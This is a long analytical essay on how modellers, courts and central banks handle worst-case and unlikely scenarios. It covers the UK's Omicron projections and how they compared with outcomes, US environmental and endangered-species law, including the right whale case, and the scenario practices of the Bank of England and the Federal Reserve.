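The percentages are also hard to compare, because the two teams used them differently. Warwick's full-severity run assumed that a booster cuts the risk of severe disease by 85%, leaving 15% of the risk. Its 50% run could represent a virus half as dangerous or a booster that leaves only 7.5% of the risk. At full severity, the share of infected people who went to hospital was about twice that of the Delta wave, and at 50% it was about the same as Delta's. In LSHTM's model, which supposedly had no mild case, the share was lower than Delta's in every age group. An infection in LSHTM's "as severe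 as Delta" runs may have been less dangerous on average than one in Warwick's "half as severe" runs.

### Whether the client left it out

The documents suggest that the mild case was missing because modellers lacked evidence for it, although Medley's remark about modelling what they are asked to model suggests that it was missing because the client had not requested it. LSHTM used the last known value for severity until it had a better one, and SPI-M-O's chairs wrote that modellers had kept severity unchanged "in the absence of any robust evidence".

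The government chose which restrictions to test. In *Omicron scenarios*, dated 22 December, Barnard, Davies and colleagues (2021) headed several slides "Requested control measures". They also added runs at 70% of Delta's severity, whether or not anyone had asked for them. The UK government said that officials ask what a policy would do, modellers choose the assumptions about the virus, and nobody in government may ask for "a 'better' or 'worse' outcome". This is the government's account of its own conduct, but the slides are consistent with it.

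The government's questions did shape the results in other ways. Medley told MPs that the models reported hospital admissions because the government had said it was most interested in those. Estimating the economic cost of restrictions was outside the modellers' job, so its absence from their results doesn't mean they thought it was small.

### What reached ministers and the press

Officials from the prime minister's office attended SAGE on 16 and 20 December, so people close to ministers had access to the range. The *SAGE 99 minutes* (2021), from the first meeting, mention a preliminary South African analysis that suggested milder disease, but conclude that it was too early to judge. They add that hospitals would still be under significant pressure even with a "modest reduction" in severity.

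The *SAGE 100 minutes* (2021), from the second meeting, give the full range of 10% to 100%. The scientists thought severity would have to be about 90% lower than Delta's to keep admissions below previous peaks, unless the wave peaked early for other reasons. They advised planners not to assume that it would. Medley said he did not know how officials turned such papers into advice, so it is unclear how much of this ministers read. Ministers kept Plan B and imposed no further national restrictions in England.

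The public saw less of the evidence, and later. LSHTM's study had been in the news for a week before the government published Warwick's first paper on 18 December, the day of the Twitter exchange. The explanation of the severities behind the committee's table did not come out until 23 December. Nelson's question was therefore fair given the evidence most people had seen, even if his answer was wrong.

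Newspapers mainly reported the top of the ranges. *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, Freedman's article for the Institute for Government think tank, quoted the headline "Scientists warn infections could hit 2 million a day". Two million was the upper end of the range for peak infections under Plan B. Freedman thought it was wrong to accuse the modellers of exaggerating, but agreed with the critics that the media, and sometimes the government's own press officers, had presented worst cases as predictions.

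A half-severity scenario then received some attention. Keeling, Brooks-Pollock and colleagues (2021) used 50% severity as their main assumption in a preprint finished just before Christmas. As The Spectator Australia reported, this scenario peaked at 13,600 admissions and 2,890 deaths a day under existing restrictions, with nearly twice as many admissions as LSHTM's most pessimistic scenario. The peak was higher despite the milder disease because the Warwick team assumed a faster-growing wave.

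### The modellers' defence

Medley and five colleagues replied to their critics on 22 December, writing in a personal capacity, in The Spectator Australia's *SPI-M modellers* (2021). They pointed out that some groups had included a less severe Omicron, and that the waves in the scenarios ranged from smaller than the previous winter's to many times larger. The South African evidence was hard to apply to Britain because many patients there had already had Covid, and because Britain's population is older. They also said it was impossible to tell which scenarios were more likely. (Even they slipped once and called the results "forecasts".)

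Medley defended the lack of probabilities at greater length before the Commons committee on 2 March 2022. He said the modellers did not know how dangerous the virus was, what the government would do or how people would behave. With more time, experts could have put rough odds on the danger. He worried that if the modellers called one scenario the most likely, ministers would look only at that one. He compared the scenarios to savings plans, whose sellers must show what customers would get at several interest rates but may not tell them which rate to expect. The modelling committee had occasionally said which outcome it expected, most famously and wrongly in September 2021.

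Greg Clark, who chaired the hearing, asked whether this left ministers without the help they needed. Medley said the modellers' guesses might be 10% more accurate than other people's, but would still be guesses. Clark answered that ministers have to decide anyway, and that an educated guess must be better than an uneducated one. Schneider had made almost the same argument about climate scenarios twenty years earlier.

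Clark seems at least partly right. Uncertainty about policy did not prevent the committee from estimating odds, because each row of the table already assumed a policy. The committee could have estimated the chance of more than 1,000 deaths a day if Plan B stayed in place, much as the LEAP panel estimated the risk of catastrophe for a given pace of AI progress. Uncertainty about behaviour was a more serious problem, and any odds would have been rough, but the committee called other things "highly likely" in the same document.

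Medley openly acknowledged the pressure towards pessimism, saying the worst thing for him would be for the government to ask, "Why didn't you tell us it could be that bad?" Clark wondered why nobody seemed to fear the opposite question, about how mild the wave might be. Medley said this was partly due to press coverage, and that people are naturally more interested in outcomes that need decisions. He denied any bias, saying the modellers had no policy in mind. That doesn't fully answer Clark's point, because modellers who expect blame only for underestimating a wave can lean towards pessimism without favouring any policy.

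The Danish modellers were more open about severity. Camilla Holten-Møller, who chaired their expert group, told the same hearing that on 17 December they had published scenarios at 50% and 100% of Delta's severity. In early January they compared both with the data and reported that the milder one looked more likely. But they too preferred not to name a likely scenario in advance, because they had once tried that and got it wrong.

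### Why half the severity might gain only two days

The government also argued, in an FAQ published on Christmas Eve, that severity mattered less than Nelson supposed. It said that if Omicron were half as severe as Delta, a single doubling of infections would cancel the benefit, and hospital admissions would rise just as fast, "merely two days later".

While infections are growing exponentially, halving the severity of a virus delays hospital admissions by one doubling time. If admissions at Delta's severity would be 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 at two-day intervals, then at half that severity they would be 500, 1,000 and 2,000, reaching each level two days later. The total delay is the doubling time multiplied by the number of halvings, so it is 4.6 days at 20% of Delta's severity and 6.6 days at 10%. Such short delays are a good reason not to wait for better data on severity before deciding.

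It fails at the peak. A wave stops growing when too few people are left to infect or when people change their behaviour, and neither depends directly on how many of the infected go to hospital. Suppose infections peak at a level that would produce 6,000 admissions a day at Delta's severity. At half that severity, admissions would peak at 3,000 a day on the same date, and the other 3,000 would be avoided rather than delayed. If hospitals can cope with 4,000 a day, the lower severity would keep admissions within capacity.

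Two days before the FAQ appeared, Dyson and Keeling (2021) reported in *Warwick Omicron Modelling* that severity had "the greatest impact" of anything they varied, because it scaled total admissions and deaths up or down. The FAQ acknowledged that halving severity would halve the number of people in hospital, all else being equal, but then discussed the speed of growth.

The same arithmetic helps explain how SAGE and JP Morgan reached opposite conclusions. Severity would have to fall by about 85%, close to SAGE's figure of 90%, to bring Warwick's 25,000 admissions a day below the previous peak of 3,800. It would have to fall by only 47% for the 7,190 a day in LSHTM's most pessimistic scenario. JP Morgan's conclusion therefore depended on LSHTM's lower peak as well as the milder virus.

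### How the scenarios compare with what happened

During the Commons hearing, Aaron Bell, an MP who had once worked as a modeller, compared the committee's table with the outcome. Deaths had peaked at about 285 a day, less than half the low end of the Plan B range. He also compared a peak of 212,000 cases with the projected 600,000 to 2 million infections, but that comparison is unfair because the first figure includes only positive tests, while the second also includes untested infections.

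A fair test uses a scenario with the same policy and severity as the real wave. The policy was Plan B. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak* (Keeling and Dyson, 2024) gives the best later estimate of severity, putting Omicron's risk of hospital admission at about 49% of Delta's (range 34 to 64%).

| Scenario | Severity compared with Delta | Restrictions | Peak admissions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
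| LSHTM, 11 December, most optimistic | 100% | Plan B | 2,410 |
| SPI-M-O, 15 December | 20–50% | Plan B | 3,000–10,000 |
| Warwick-led preprint, weakest controls | 50% | Similar to Plan B | 13,600 |
| Warwick-led preprint, strongest controls | 50% | Short lockdown | 1,850 |
| What happened | About 49% | Plan B | About 2,000 |

The preprint's run with the weakest controls is the closest match on both counts, and it was too high by a factor of almost seven. The government imposed no new restrictions in this case, so the run can't be defended on the grounds the government gives in its FAQ, where it warns against comparing a scenario that assumes no new restrictions to a wave with them.

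LSHTM's most optimistic scenario came much closer, partly because two errors offset each other. It overestimated the virus's severity and underestimated how fast it would spread. When the team updated the growth rate later in December, the peak in its optimistic scenario rose to between 4,000 and 7,000.

Keeling and Dyson attribute most of the gap to behaviour. In the preprint's run with the weakest controls, behaviour held transmission at 68% of its level under pre-pandemic mixing. The actual figure seems to have fallen from about 65% in early December to about 35%, close to what the preprint assumed for a moderate lockdown. The drop began around 13 December in all seven regions of England. Keeling and Dyson's model gives a peak of about 27,000 admissions a day with Omicron's true severity but without this change in behaviour. A shorter infectious period and the rapid booster campaign also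 helped lower the real peak.

Their simplest model shows how the two main causes combine. Halving the growth rate of infections from 0.4 to 0.2 a day lowers the peak from 4.4% of the population infected per day to 1.9%. Halving the severity as well cuts peak admissions to about 22% of the original level. Neither change alone would have brought Warwick's early projections down to the wave that occurred.

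The two authors' explanation calls for some caution because they were assessing their own team's work. They also inferred changes in behaviour, rather than measuring them directly, from the reduction in transmission their model needed to fit the data. That reduction could also reflect other errors in the model. Surveys from the time do show more testing, more mask-wearing and fewer contacts, which supports their explanation.

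The committee's table does better if the comparison is based on how much people mixed rather than on what the law required. The Step 1 row gave ranges of 1,500 to 5,000 admissions and 200 to 2,000 deaths a day, and the real peaks fell inside both. The committee had warned that voluntary changes in behaviour could make a big difference in either direction. Dyson and Keeling went further on 22 December and wrote that their Plan B scenario was "likely to be an overestimate" for this reason, so they did not expect the wave it described. However, the Plan B row in the committee's table did not include the actual outcome.

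Nelson focused on severity, which was the smaller part of the problem, and he was wrong to think that all the modellers had ignored it. Keeling and Dyson now largely agree with him about how the modellers presented it. They write that, without evidence for other assumptions, the runs with lower severity or different behaviour were "largely supplementary" and were not fully reflected in the main results, although some of them closely matched what happened.

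## Worst cases in American environmental law

American agencies that assess environmental harm have less freedom than Britain's Covid modellers had to choose which scenarios to emphasise, because the law may dictate whether they describe the likely outcome or the worst one. From 1978 to 1986, federal rules required agencies to describe a worst case when essential information was missing from an environmental impact statement. In 2023 a court held that officials may not rely on worst cases when they judge whether fishing threatens an endangered whale. In 2025 President Trump told agencies to avoid relying on "highly unlikely" scenarios, with some exceptions.

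### From worst cases to foreseeable catastrophes

The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before they approve a major project that would significantly affect the environment. Agencies may still approve a harmful project once they have described the harm. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued binding rules for these statements.

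One rule applied when an agency could not find out something important because the research would cost too much or nobody knew how to do it. If the agency still wanted to go ahead, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and say how likely that case was. For one proposed oil port, the worst case was a tanker losing its entire cargo.

Yost (1983), the lawyer who led the drafting, said the rule applied only in "rare but important circumstances". Critics thought it had no natural limit, because anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune. For example, the tanker could lose its cargo in a storm, beside a seabird colony, in the breeding season. Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the fault-tree experiments, told the council that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".

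In 1983 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) proposed requiring agencies to analyse a worst case only if the harm passed an initial threshold of probability. It withdrew the proposal the next year, after some people objected that unlikely but severe harms would get less attention. The council then proposed dropping the worst-case requirement altogether (CEQ 1985). It was concerned that the requirement had led judges to go beyond the "rule of reason", a legal principle under which impact statements need not discuss remote and highly speculative consequences.

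In its final rule, the Council on Environmental Quality (1986) required agencies that could not obtain information to admit that it was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible harm by generally accepted methods. These duties covered "reasonably foreseeable" harms, which the council defined to include catastrophes "even if their probability of occurrence is low". The analysis had to rest on credible scientific evidence and not on "pure conjecture".

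The council's test for including a catastrophe was the quality of the evidence, whereas the Yucca Mountain rule uses a numerical probability. A scenario such as the rapid ice loss that the IPCC kept out of its 2007 range could pass the council's test, because scientists had evidence for it even though they could not say how likely it was. An agency that left out a disaster for lack of credible evidence had not shown it to be impossible.

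After the change, agencies no longer had to indicate how probable a disaster was, so they could describe a catastrophe in an impact statement without saying whether its chance was one in ten or one in a million. The council declined a request to restore that duty, though it encouraged agencies to give probabilities when the data were fairly reliable. It responded similarly to a request that agencies identify the most likely outcome.

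### The Supreme Court and the ski resort

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court considered whether the National Environmental Policy Act itself required agencies to analyze worst cases, regardless of the Council on Environmental Quality's rules. The Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort with 16 lifts on a mountain in Washington State. It estimated that development around the resort might reduce the local mule deer herd by 15%, and also reported the state game department's view that the loss could exceed 50%.

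An appeals court ruled that if the Forest Service could not get adequate information about the deer, it had to analyse the worst case. The judges thought that the council's old rule had only written down what courts already required, and that the council therefore could not abolish the duty.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. In the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, Justice Stevens explained that earlier courts had required agencies to describe harms despite uncertainty, but had not required them to do so through a worst case. He also quoted the council's assurance that agencies still had to describe "a remote, but potentially severe impact". Agencies no longer had to construct the worst case they could imagine, but they still had to discuss unlikely disasters for which there was good evidence.

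The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled more than ten million gallons of oil off Alaska just over five weeks before the ruling. A law-journal article, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, calls the timing ironic. But the 1986 rule would hardly have let an agency dismiss a large tanker spill as pure conjecture, so the ruling did less to let agencies ignore such accidents than the timing suggests.

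The 1986 rule is no longer in force. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had told the Council on Environmental Quality to issue binding rules, and the council removed all its rules that April. It confirmed the decision in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), concluding that without the 1977 order it had no authority to bind other agencies.

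The Act still requires agencies to describe "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but the government-wide definition that expressly included unlikely catastrophes is gone. Each agency now follows its own procedures. The Interior Department's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), for example, explains that the department moved most of its procedures into a handbook so that it could change them more quickly. In a separate case in May 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' reasonable conclusions about these reviews.

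Agencies can still discuss unlikely catastrophes, but if a new impact statement mentions none, readers can no longer assume that a common federal rule required the agency to look for them.

### The right whale projection

Before the National Marine Fisheries Service licenses fishing in federal waters, the Endangered Species Act requires the Service's experts to write a "biological opinion" on whether the fishing is likely to jeopardise the survival of a protected species. One such species is the North Atlantic right whale, whose population peaked at almost 500 in 2011 and had fallen to 368 in the Service's 2022 assessment. Most right whales die when ships hit them or when they become entangled in fishing gear.

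In 2021 the National Marine Fisheries Service estimated how many whales the federal lobster and Jonah crab fisheries kill. Judge Ginsburg (2023) described the evidence in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. From 2010 to 2018, investigators had confirmed only two deaths or serious injuries from entanglements that began in the United States. But they couldn't trace most entanglements to any country, and the Service believed that people find fewer than half of the whales that die.

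The Service filled the gaps with assumptions. It attributed to American fisheries half of the whale deaths of unknown origin and half of the unseen deaths. To estimate how often whales become entangled, it put aside the confirmed cases and used a study of scars, which gave a higher figure. It concluded that the two fisheries kill about 46 whales a decade.

The court called this figure, which is about 20 times the confirmed rate, "a staggering departure" from the two confirmed deaths. But a count of confirmed cases is bound to be too low. As an invented example, suppose people find 40% of the dead whales and can trace 20% of those to a country. If the traced deaths are typical, two of them imply 25 deaths in all. Much of the gap could therefore come from missing data, regardless of how much the Service's caution added.

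The division between countries is easier to criticise. If 90 deaths a decade are unseen or untraced, the United States is assigned 45 of them under an even split and about 23 if its share is a quarter. Most of the deaths that investigators could trace, particularly in recent years, happened in Canada. Canada did little to survey the Gulf of St Lawrence before 2017, so many deaths there may have gone unrecorded.

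The Service then projected the fisheries' effects over the next five decades. The projection included its own plan to cut entanglements in federal fisheries to almost zero by 2030, and with those cuts the Service found fishing unlikely to jeopardise the whale. The pessimistic assumptions thus strengthened the case for deep cuts but did not lead the Service to close the fishery. The Service estimated that the first round of restrictions would cost lobstermen $50 million to $90 million over six years.

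The Service acknowledged that where data were uncertain, it had used values "representing the worst case scenario", and that its model results therefore "very likely overestimate the likelihood of a declining population". The court shortened this to say that the modelling was "very likely" wrong, and President Trump later repeated the shortened version.

The shorter version changes the meaning. If a model gives an 80% chance that the population will decline, and the true chance is 60%, the model has overestimated the chance of a decline, but a decline is still more likely than not. The Service had conceded that its probabilities were probably too high, which is different from conceding that the whales would probably be fine.

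### The benefit of the doubt

The Service argued that limited data had forced it to make assumptions. When the evidence allowed a range of values, it generally chose one that implied a higher risk to the whale. It thought Congress required this because, according to a 1979 congressional report, changes to the Act continued to "give the benefit of the doubt to the species". In court it added that the Act does not specify how to handle uncertain data, which left the method to its discretion. It also argued that it had chosen the worse case only from among reasonably likely ones.

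There is also a practical argument for the Service's approach. The extinction of a whale species is permanent, whereas the Service can lift a fishing restriction that turns out to be unnecessary.

The court rejected the Service's approach, holding that "likely" in the Act means more likely than not and that the Service must use the best available data, "not the most pessimistic". Congress had chosen the word deliberately. Until 1979, agencies had to ensure that their projects did not jeopardise a species at all, and the Supreme Court had stopped work on a $100 million dam to save the snail darter, a three-inch fish. Congress then changed the test to "not likely to jeopardize".

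The judges gave little weight to half a sentence in a congressional report, which is not law. They pointed out that when Congress wants caution, it says so in the statute, as in the Clean Air Act's "adequate margin of safety". They also argued that protecting a species can have worst cases too, since closing a fishery could destroy thousands of jobs and favouring one protected species may endanger another.

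The arithmetic supports the court's main point, because pessimistic choices multiply. If an estimate is the product of three uncertain numbers, and an analyst sets each one 50% above its best estimate, the result is about 3.4 times what the best estimates would give. Such a calculation can help show how bad things might get, but it is a poor way to find out whether harm is more likely than not, which was the question Congress had asked.

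However, the court's approach can bias the result in the other direction. The court held that the Service must disregard a possible effect when the uncertainty is too deep for a reasoned prediction, because the Service's own regulations count only effects that are "reasonably certain to occur". Disregarding an effect amounts to setting it at zero, which favours the fishery much as assuming the worst case favours the whale. The court expected such deep uncertainty to be uncommon, but that is when a zero is hardest to justify.

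### What the court left open

The court did not find that 46 deaths a decade was the wrong number. It also did not decide whether the equal division between the two countries was reasonable, because it could not know what the Service would have assumed without its presumption in favour of the whale. The Service could choose the same division again for scientific reasons, and the court said it would defer to predictions made that way. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the judges also did not address whether the Service had adequately considered evidence that climate change was driving whales into Canadian waters.

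The law-journal article *Turning Tides* argues that the ruling limits how well biological opinions can protect endangered species and prevents the Service from using predictive models to assess jeopardy. The first claim seems right for species with poor data, but the second goes too far in light of that promise of deference.

The decision's immediate effect was modest. The court cancelled the biological opinion only for lobster and Jonah crab, and left the Service's restrictions in force while the Service reconsidered them. Congress had already declared those restrictions sufficient until the end of 2028. The State of Maine, which had joined the lobstermen's side, nevertheless announced in *Court Decision a Major Win for Maine’s Lobster Industry* that the Service had to go "back to the drawing board" on the restrictions.

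### The 2025 executive order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an order on how federal agencies should use science, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). He gave the whale case and agencies' use of RCP8.5, the high-end climate scenario, as examples of misleading science. The provision on unlikely scenarios has two sentences, and each creates a different duty.

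Under the first, federal employees "shall be transparent about the likelihood of the assumptions and scenarios used". Under the second, agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions and scenarios in their decisions only "where required by law or otherwise pertinent to the agency's action".

The second sentence restricts only what agencies rely on when they make decisions, so scientists may still study an unlikely scenario and publish the results. The exception for "pertinent" scenarios is also very broad, since an official assessing a dam could argue that an extreme flood is pertinent to the dam's safety.

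The order has other exceptions. Agency heads decide whether it applies to foreign affairs, defence, national security and homeland security. The White House budget director can waive any requirement for good cause. The order covers the science behind a decision but not the policy judgement, so an official can accept a realistic estimate and still choose a cautious policy.

Agencies had 30 days to start following these rules. They also had to review what they had done under the Biden administration and, where the law allowed, bring it into line with the order. A senior appointee in each agency oversees complaints about violations, and the order gives private citizens no new right to sue. So the people who decide whether a scenario was "highly unlikely" are mostly inside the government, and some are political appointees.

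The order gives no number for "highly unlikely". One official might draw the line at a 10% chance and another at one in a million. It is also unclear whether the restriction applies only to scenarios that are both highly unlikely and overly precautionary, or whether either is enough.

### Stating a likelihood and leaving a scenario out

A duty to state how likely a scenario is can conflict with a duty to leave it out, because omitting the scenario withholds information that the first duty would give readers. American rules have combined the two duties in several ways.

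| Rule | Use of worst or unlikely cases | Stating how likely they are |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statements, 1978 | Required when important information was unobtainable | Required |
| Impact statements, 1986 | Catastrophes required if credible evidence supported them | Encouraged |
| Endangered Species Act, as the court read it in 2023 | The Service may not use worst cases to favour a species | Not decided |
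| Executive order, 2025 | Agencies may rely on highly unlikely cases only if the law requires it or they are pertinent | Required |

There is a strong argument for stating likelihoods, because officials who don't know that an estimate is already cautious may add a safety margin of their own. If scientists double their best estimate of a risk to be safe, and officials then double it again, the policy guards against four times the expected harm without anyone having chosen that. Hidden caution also makes risks hard to compare, because the one that looks largest may only have had the most pessimistic analysts. If officials are given both a best estimate and a labelled worst case, they can decide openly how cautious to be.

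None of this justifies leaving out unlikely scenarios. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and a $100 million safeguard would prevent it. The expected damage is $200 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. If officials exclude the accident as highly unlikely, they count its expected damage as zero, and the safeguard looks like a waste of money. The deadliest accidents in the 1975 reactor study were far less likely than this one, but they were a large part of the reason for studying reactor safety.

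A defender of the order could reply that the exception protects such accidents because they are obviously pertinent, and careful officials may read it that way. But the restriction would have little effect if the exception covered every serious unlikely accident, and a narrower reading would let officials omit some of those accidents from the analysis. A numerical threshold, like the one for Yucca Mountain, would at least let outsiders see which reading officials had used.

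The order's examples mostly support the first duty. It objects to the use of RCP8.5 partly because people presented an unlikely future as a likely one, which an honest label would correct. In the whale case, the Service had already clearly labeled its values as worst-case. The court faulted it for using them to answer a question about what was likely. That is a good reason to keep worst cases out of that particular calculation, but not out of agency decisions in general.

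Scenarios of unknown probability are harder to fit into either duty. An agency can admit that nobody knows their odds, but it can't honestly call them highly unlikely. An official could easily make that mistake with the IPCC's storyline of almost two metres of sea-level rise, by taking the "low-likelihood" label at face value and excluding the storyline as improbable, although the IPCC had never made that judgement.

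## Central banks: from one central forecast to several scenarios

Central banks face no order like President Trump's, and they have tried publishing scenarios both with and without probabilities. Changes in interest rates take time to affect prices, so a central bank has to act on a view of where inflation is heading, and it usually publishes that view. For most of the past 30 years, the Bank of England published a central inflation forecast with probabilities drawn around it. In April 2026, it instead published three scenarios without probabilities or a central forecast.

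### The fan chart and its centre

The Bank introduced its fan chart in 1996. The chart shows future inflation as coloured bands that widen over time and are darkest in the middle, so readers can see roughly how likely inflation is to land in any part of the range. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026), a study of how central banks handle risk, credits the Bank as the first central bank to publish explicit probabilities of this kind. The Bank based them on past forecast errors and its own judgement.

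The central forecast in the fan chart was the mode, or most likely outcome. Alan Taylor sits on the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates. In his June speech *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), he described this forecast as the committee's best collective judgement of the "most likely path" for inflation.

When the risks are lopsided, the mode differs from the median and the mean. Suppose the committee thinks 2% inflation is most likely, but that overshoots would tend to be twice as large as undershoots. It could draw this by joining the left half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point to the right half of one with a standard deviation of 2. The wider half then contains two-thirds of the probability. The mode is 2%, the median about 2.6% and the mean 2.8%. The committee could truthfully publish a central forecast exactly on its 2% target while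 believing there was a two-in-three chance of overshooting it. A newspaper that printed only the central line would leave out this risk, which the fan would show.

The Bank also based its central path on the assumption that interest rates and energy prices would follow the paths implied by financial markets. Taylor points out that market interest rates include a premium for risk, and that they have recently been higher than the rates investors say they expect. The committee could therefore publish a "most likely" path for inflation based on interest rates that few people considered the most likely.

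Bank staff later traced much of their largest error, for late 2022, to energy prices and other global factors they hadn't foreseen. Taylor compares blaming the forecasters for this to grading this week's homework with last week's answers. That defence is fair for a projection, but readers who took "most likely" to mean "most likely, all things considered" had reason to feel let down.

### The Bernanke review and Scenarios A, B and C

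After those errors the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In 2024 he criticised fan charts as hard to interpret and poor at explaining the reasons for a risk, and recommended using more scenarios. A fan chart can show a 10% chance of inflation above 5% without showing what would cause it. The cause matters because the committee would largely ignore a brief rise in fuel prices but would raise interest rates to stop a spiral of wages and prices.

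According to Adrian and colleagues, the Bank began publishing explicit scenarios in November 2025. It still puts fan charts in its online data, but now bases them only on past forecast errors. Taylor thinks the charts have a worse reputation than they deserve, mainly because the Bank sometimes got the central forecast or the skew wrong and had no separate way to discuss tail events.

By April 2026, war in the Middle East had pushed oil to around $100 a barrel. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month presents three scenarios "without any one being designated as a central projection". They differ mainly in energy prices and in "second-round effects", which occur when higher energy prices lead workers to seek higher wages and firms to raise their own prices.

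| Scenario | Oil price: peak, then mid-2029 | Second-round effects | Peak inflation | Inflation in mid-2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $108, $72 | None | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| B | $108, $81 | Modest | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| C | $130, $92 | Strong | 6.2% | 2.6% |

All three are projections, because they assume that the Bank's interest rate follows the path markets expected in April. This assumption matters most for Scenario C, where the staff's illustrative calculations have the Bank raising its rate from 3.75% to about 5.25%, which lowers peak inflation. The 6.2% figure therefore applies to a case in which energy prices soar and the Bank does no more than investors expected.

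The Bank gave no probabilities, though its governor, Andrew Bailey, said he placed more weight on Scenario B. The Bank described Scenario C's energy prices only as lying in the "upper tail" of the distribution implied by options, contracts whose prices reflect how likely investors think a large price move is. Taylor later put those energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile. That percentile covers only energy prices, and Scenario C also requires strong second-round effects. If these effects followed such a price rise half the time, the chance of both would be about 2.5%. Taylor suspects that a shock that large might itself cause them, which would put the chance nearer 5%.

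Three paths for energy prices and three strengths of second-round effects make nine combinations, of which the Bank published three. It chose those pairings because the committee had judged that bigger energy shocks tend to cause bigger second-round effects, but the committee had not ruled out the other six. Taylor plotted all nine, and another member, Megan Greene, has discussed one that combines Scenario B's energy prices with stronger second-round effects.

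Taylor also repeats a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, that people shown an odd number of scenarios tend to assume the middle one is central. Taylor's reconstruction of what the Bank would traditionally have published lies between Scenarios A and B, so a reader who took B as central would be only slightly too high. Giving each scenario a one-third chance would be a much bigger mistake, because it would make Scenario C several times as likely as option prices implied.

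### The Federal Reserve's baseline and alternatives

Staff at the Federal Reserve Board brief policymakers on a baseline forecast and, typically, six or seven alternative scenarios. Each alternative has a title (such as "Housing Slump"), a short explanation and a set of figures, but no probability. The staff have consistently described the baseline as the most likely path. "We have alleged for years that we have a modal forecast," their research director told policymakers in 1985. The briefings become public only after five years. Herbst, Konzem and Scofield (2026) collected 1,265 of the alternatives in *Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020*.

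From 2008 the staff regularly published a separate judgement, in words, on whether the risks were balanced. Herbst and colleagues found that the staff did not include more bad scenarios when they thought the risks to growth were on the downside, so a reader can't work out the staff's view of the risks by counting scenarios.

Readers also can't learn much from a scenario's disappearance. Adrian and colleagues found that the staff typically had no formal criterion for choosing which risks to explore and kept no systematic record of why they added or dropped a scenario. In late 2007, for example, the staff replaced "Greater housing correction with larger fallout" with a more severe scenario, "Credit Crunch". Someone comparing the lists of scenarios before and after the change might have mistakenly thought the staff had become less worried about housing.

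Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also used judgement to weight each of their scenarios, and combined them into a full probability distribution. In December 2007, the month a severe recession began, they put the chance that the economy would shrink in 2008 at roughly 15%. A survey of professional forecasters showed much less concern.

The weighting probably deserves only part of the credit. The New York Fed supervises the largest banks and talks to bond dealers every day, so its staff could see trouble that outside forecasters could not. But the weights let them tell their president how worried they were. The Board's "Credit Crunch" scenario had growth of −0.4% in 2008, but the staff did not indicate how likely they thought this was.

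### How the Fed's scenarios compared with what happened

For each meeting from 2000 to the start of the pandemic, Herbst and colleagues checked which path, the baseline or one of the alternatives, came closest to actual growth and core inflation (which excludes food and energy) a year later. The baseline was closest 16% of the time, compared with about 14% for a path chosen at random. They conclude that the alternatives were plausible.

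The baseline may still have been a good estimate of the most likely path, because even a good baseline will seldom be the scenario closest to the outcome if the alternatives are near it. Suppose the baseline is 2% growth, the alternatives are 1.5% and 2.5%, and actual growth follows a bell curve centred on 2% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The baseline is then the mode, median and mean of the distribution, but it is the closest scenario only when growth lands between 1.75% and 2.25%, which happens 13% of the time. Otherwise one of the alternatives is closest, however extreme the outcome.

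The alternative scenarios often predicted the direction of events correctly but not their size. From 2006 to 2009, scenarios about financial trouble were consistently more accurate than the baseline, but even the closest ones missed the depth of the crisis by a wide margin. In the calmer years from 2012 to 2017, the baseline was often the closest.

Herbst and colleagues also list each year's most accurate path, such as "Housing Slump" from June 2006 and "Business Pessimism" from March 2007. The list is less impressive than it looks, because eight meetings a year with seven or eight paths at each gave them about 60 to choose from, and one was likely to fit.

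### Scenario synthesis, step by step

*Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to calculate weights for scenarios. The method needs a reference forecast, which is a full probability distribution from another source, such as a survey or a statistical model.

Most scenarios are published as a single path, so the first step is to turn each one into a distribution. The method changes the baseline's distribution as little as possible while moving its median to the scenario's figure. In December 2007, the Fed staff's baseline was growth of 1.3%, with less than a 10% chance of growth below −0.4%, the figure in the "Credit Crunch" scenario. To represent that scenario, the method scales up the probabilities of all outcomes below −0.4% until they total 50%, and scales down the probabilities of all outcomes above it until they also total 50%.

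The second step is to find the weights that make the mixture of distributions hardest to tell apart from the reference. Suppose an outcome is drawn from either the mixture or the reference, chosen at random, and a statistician who knows both has to judge which it came from. The score is the average probability that the statistician gives to the wrong answer. It equals the product of an outcome's probabilities under the two distributions divided by their sum, added up over all outcomes. The maximum is 0.5, when the two distributions are identical and the statistician can only guess.

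Suppose the baseline gives a 5% chance of recession, a severe scenario gives 50%, and the reference forecast gives 20%. Putting two-thirds of the weight on the baseline and one-third on the severe scenario matches the reference forecast's recession chance, because (2/3 × 5%) + (1/3 × 50%) = 20%. The severe scenario's weight is 33%, although the chance of a recession is only 20%.

The weight measures how much a scenario helps to reproduce the reference. Adrian and colleagues warn that it isn't generally the probability that the scenario will happen. It would be if all the scenarios came from the same model as the reference, never overlapped and covered every possibility, but real sets rarely meet those conditions. But in their own sample summary for policymakers, they put about 48% of the weight "on the Baseline materializing", which most people would read as a 48% chance.

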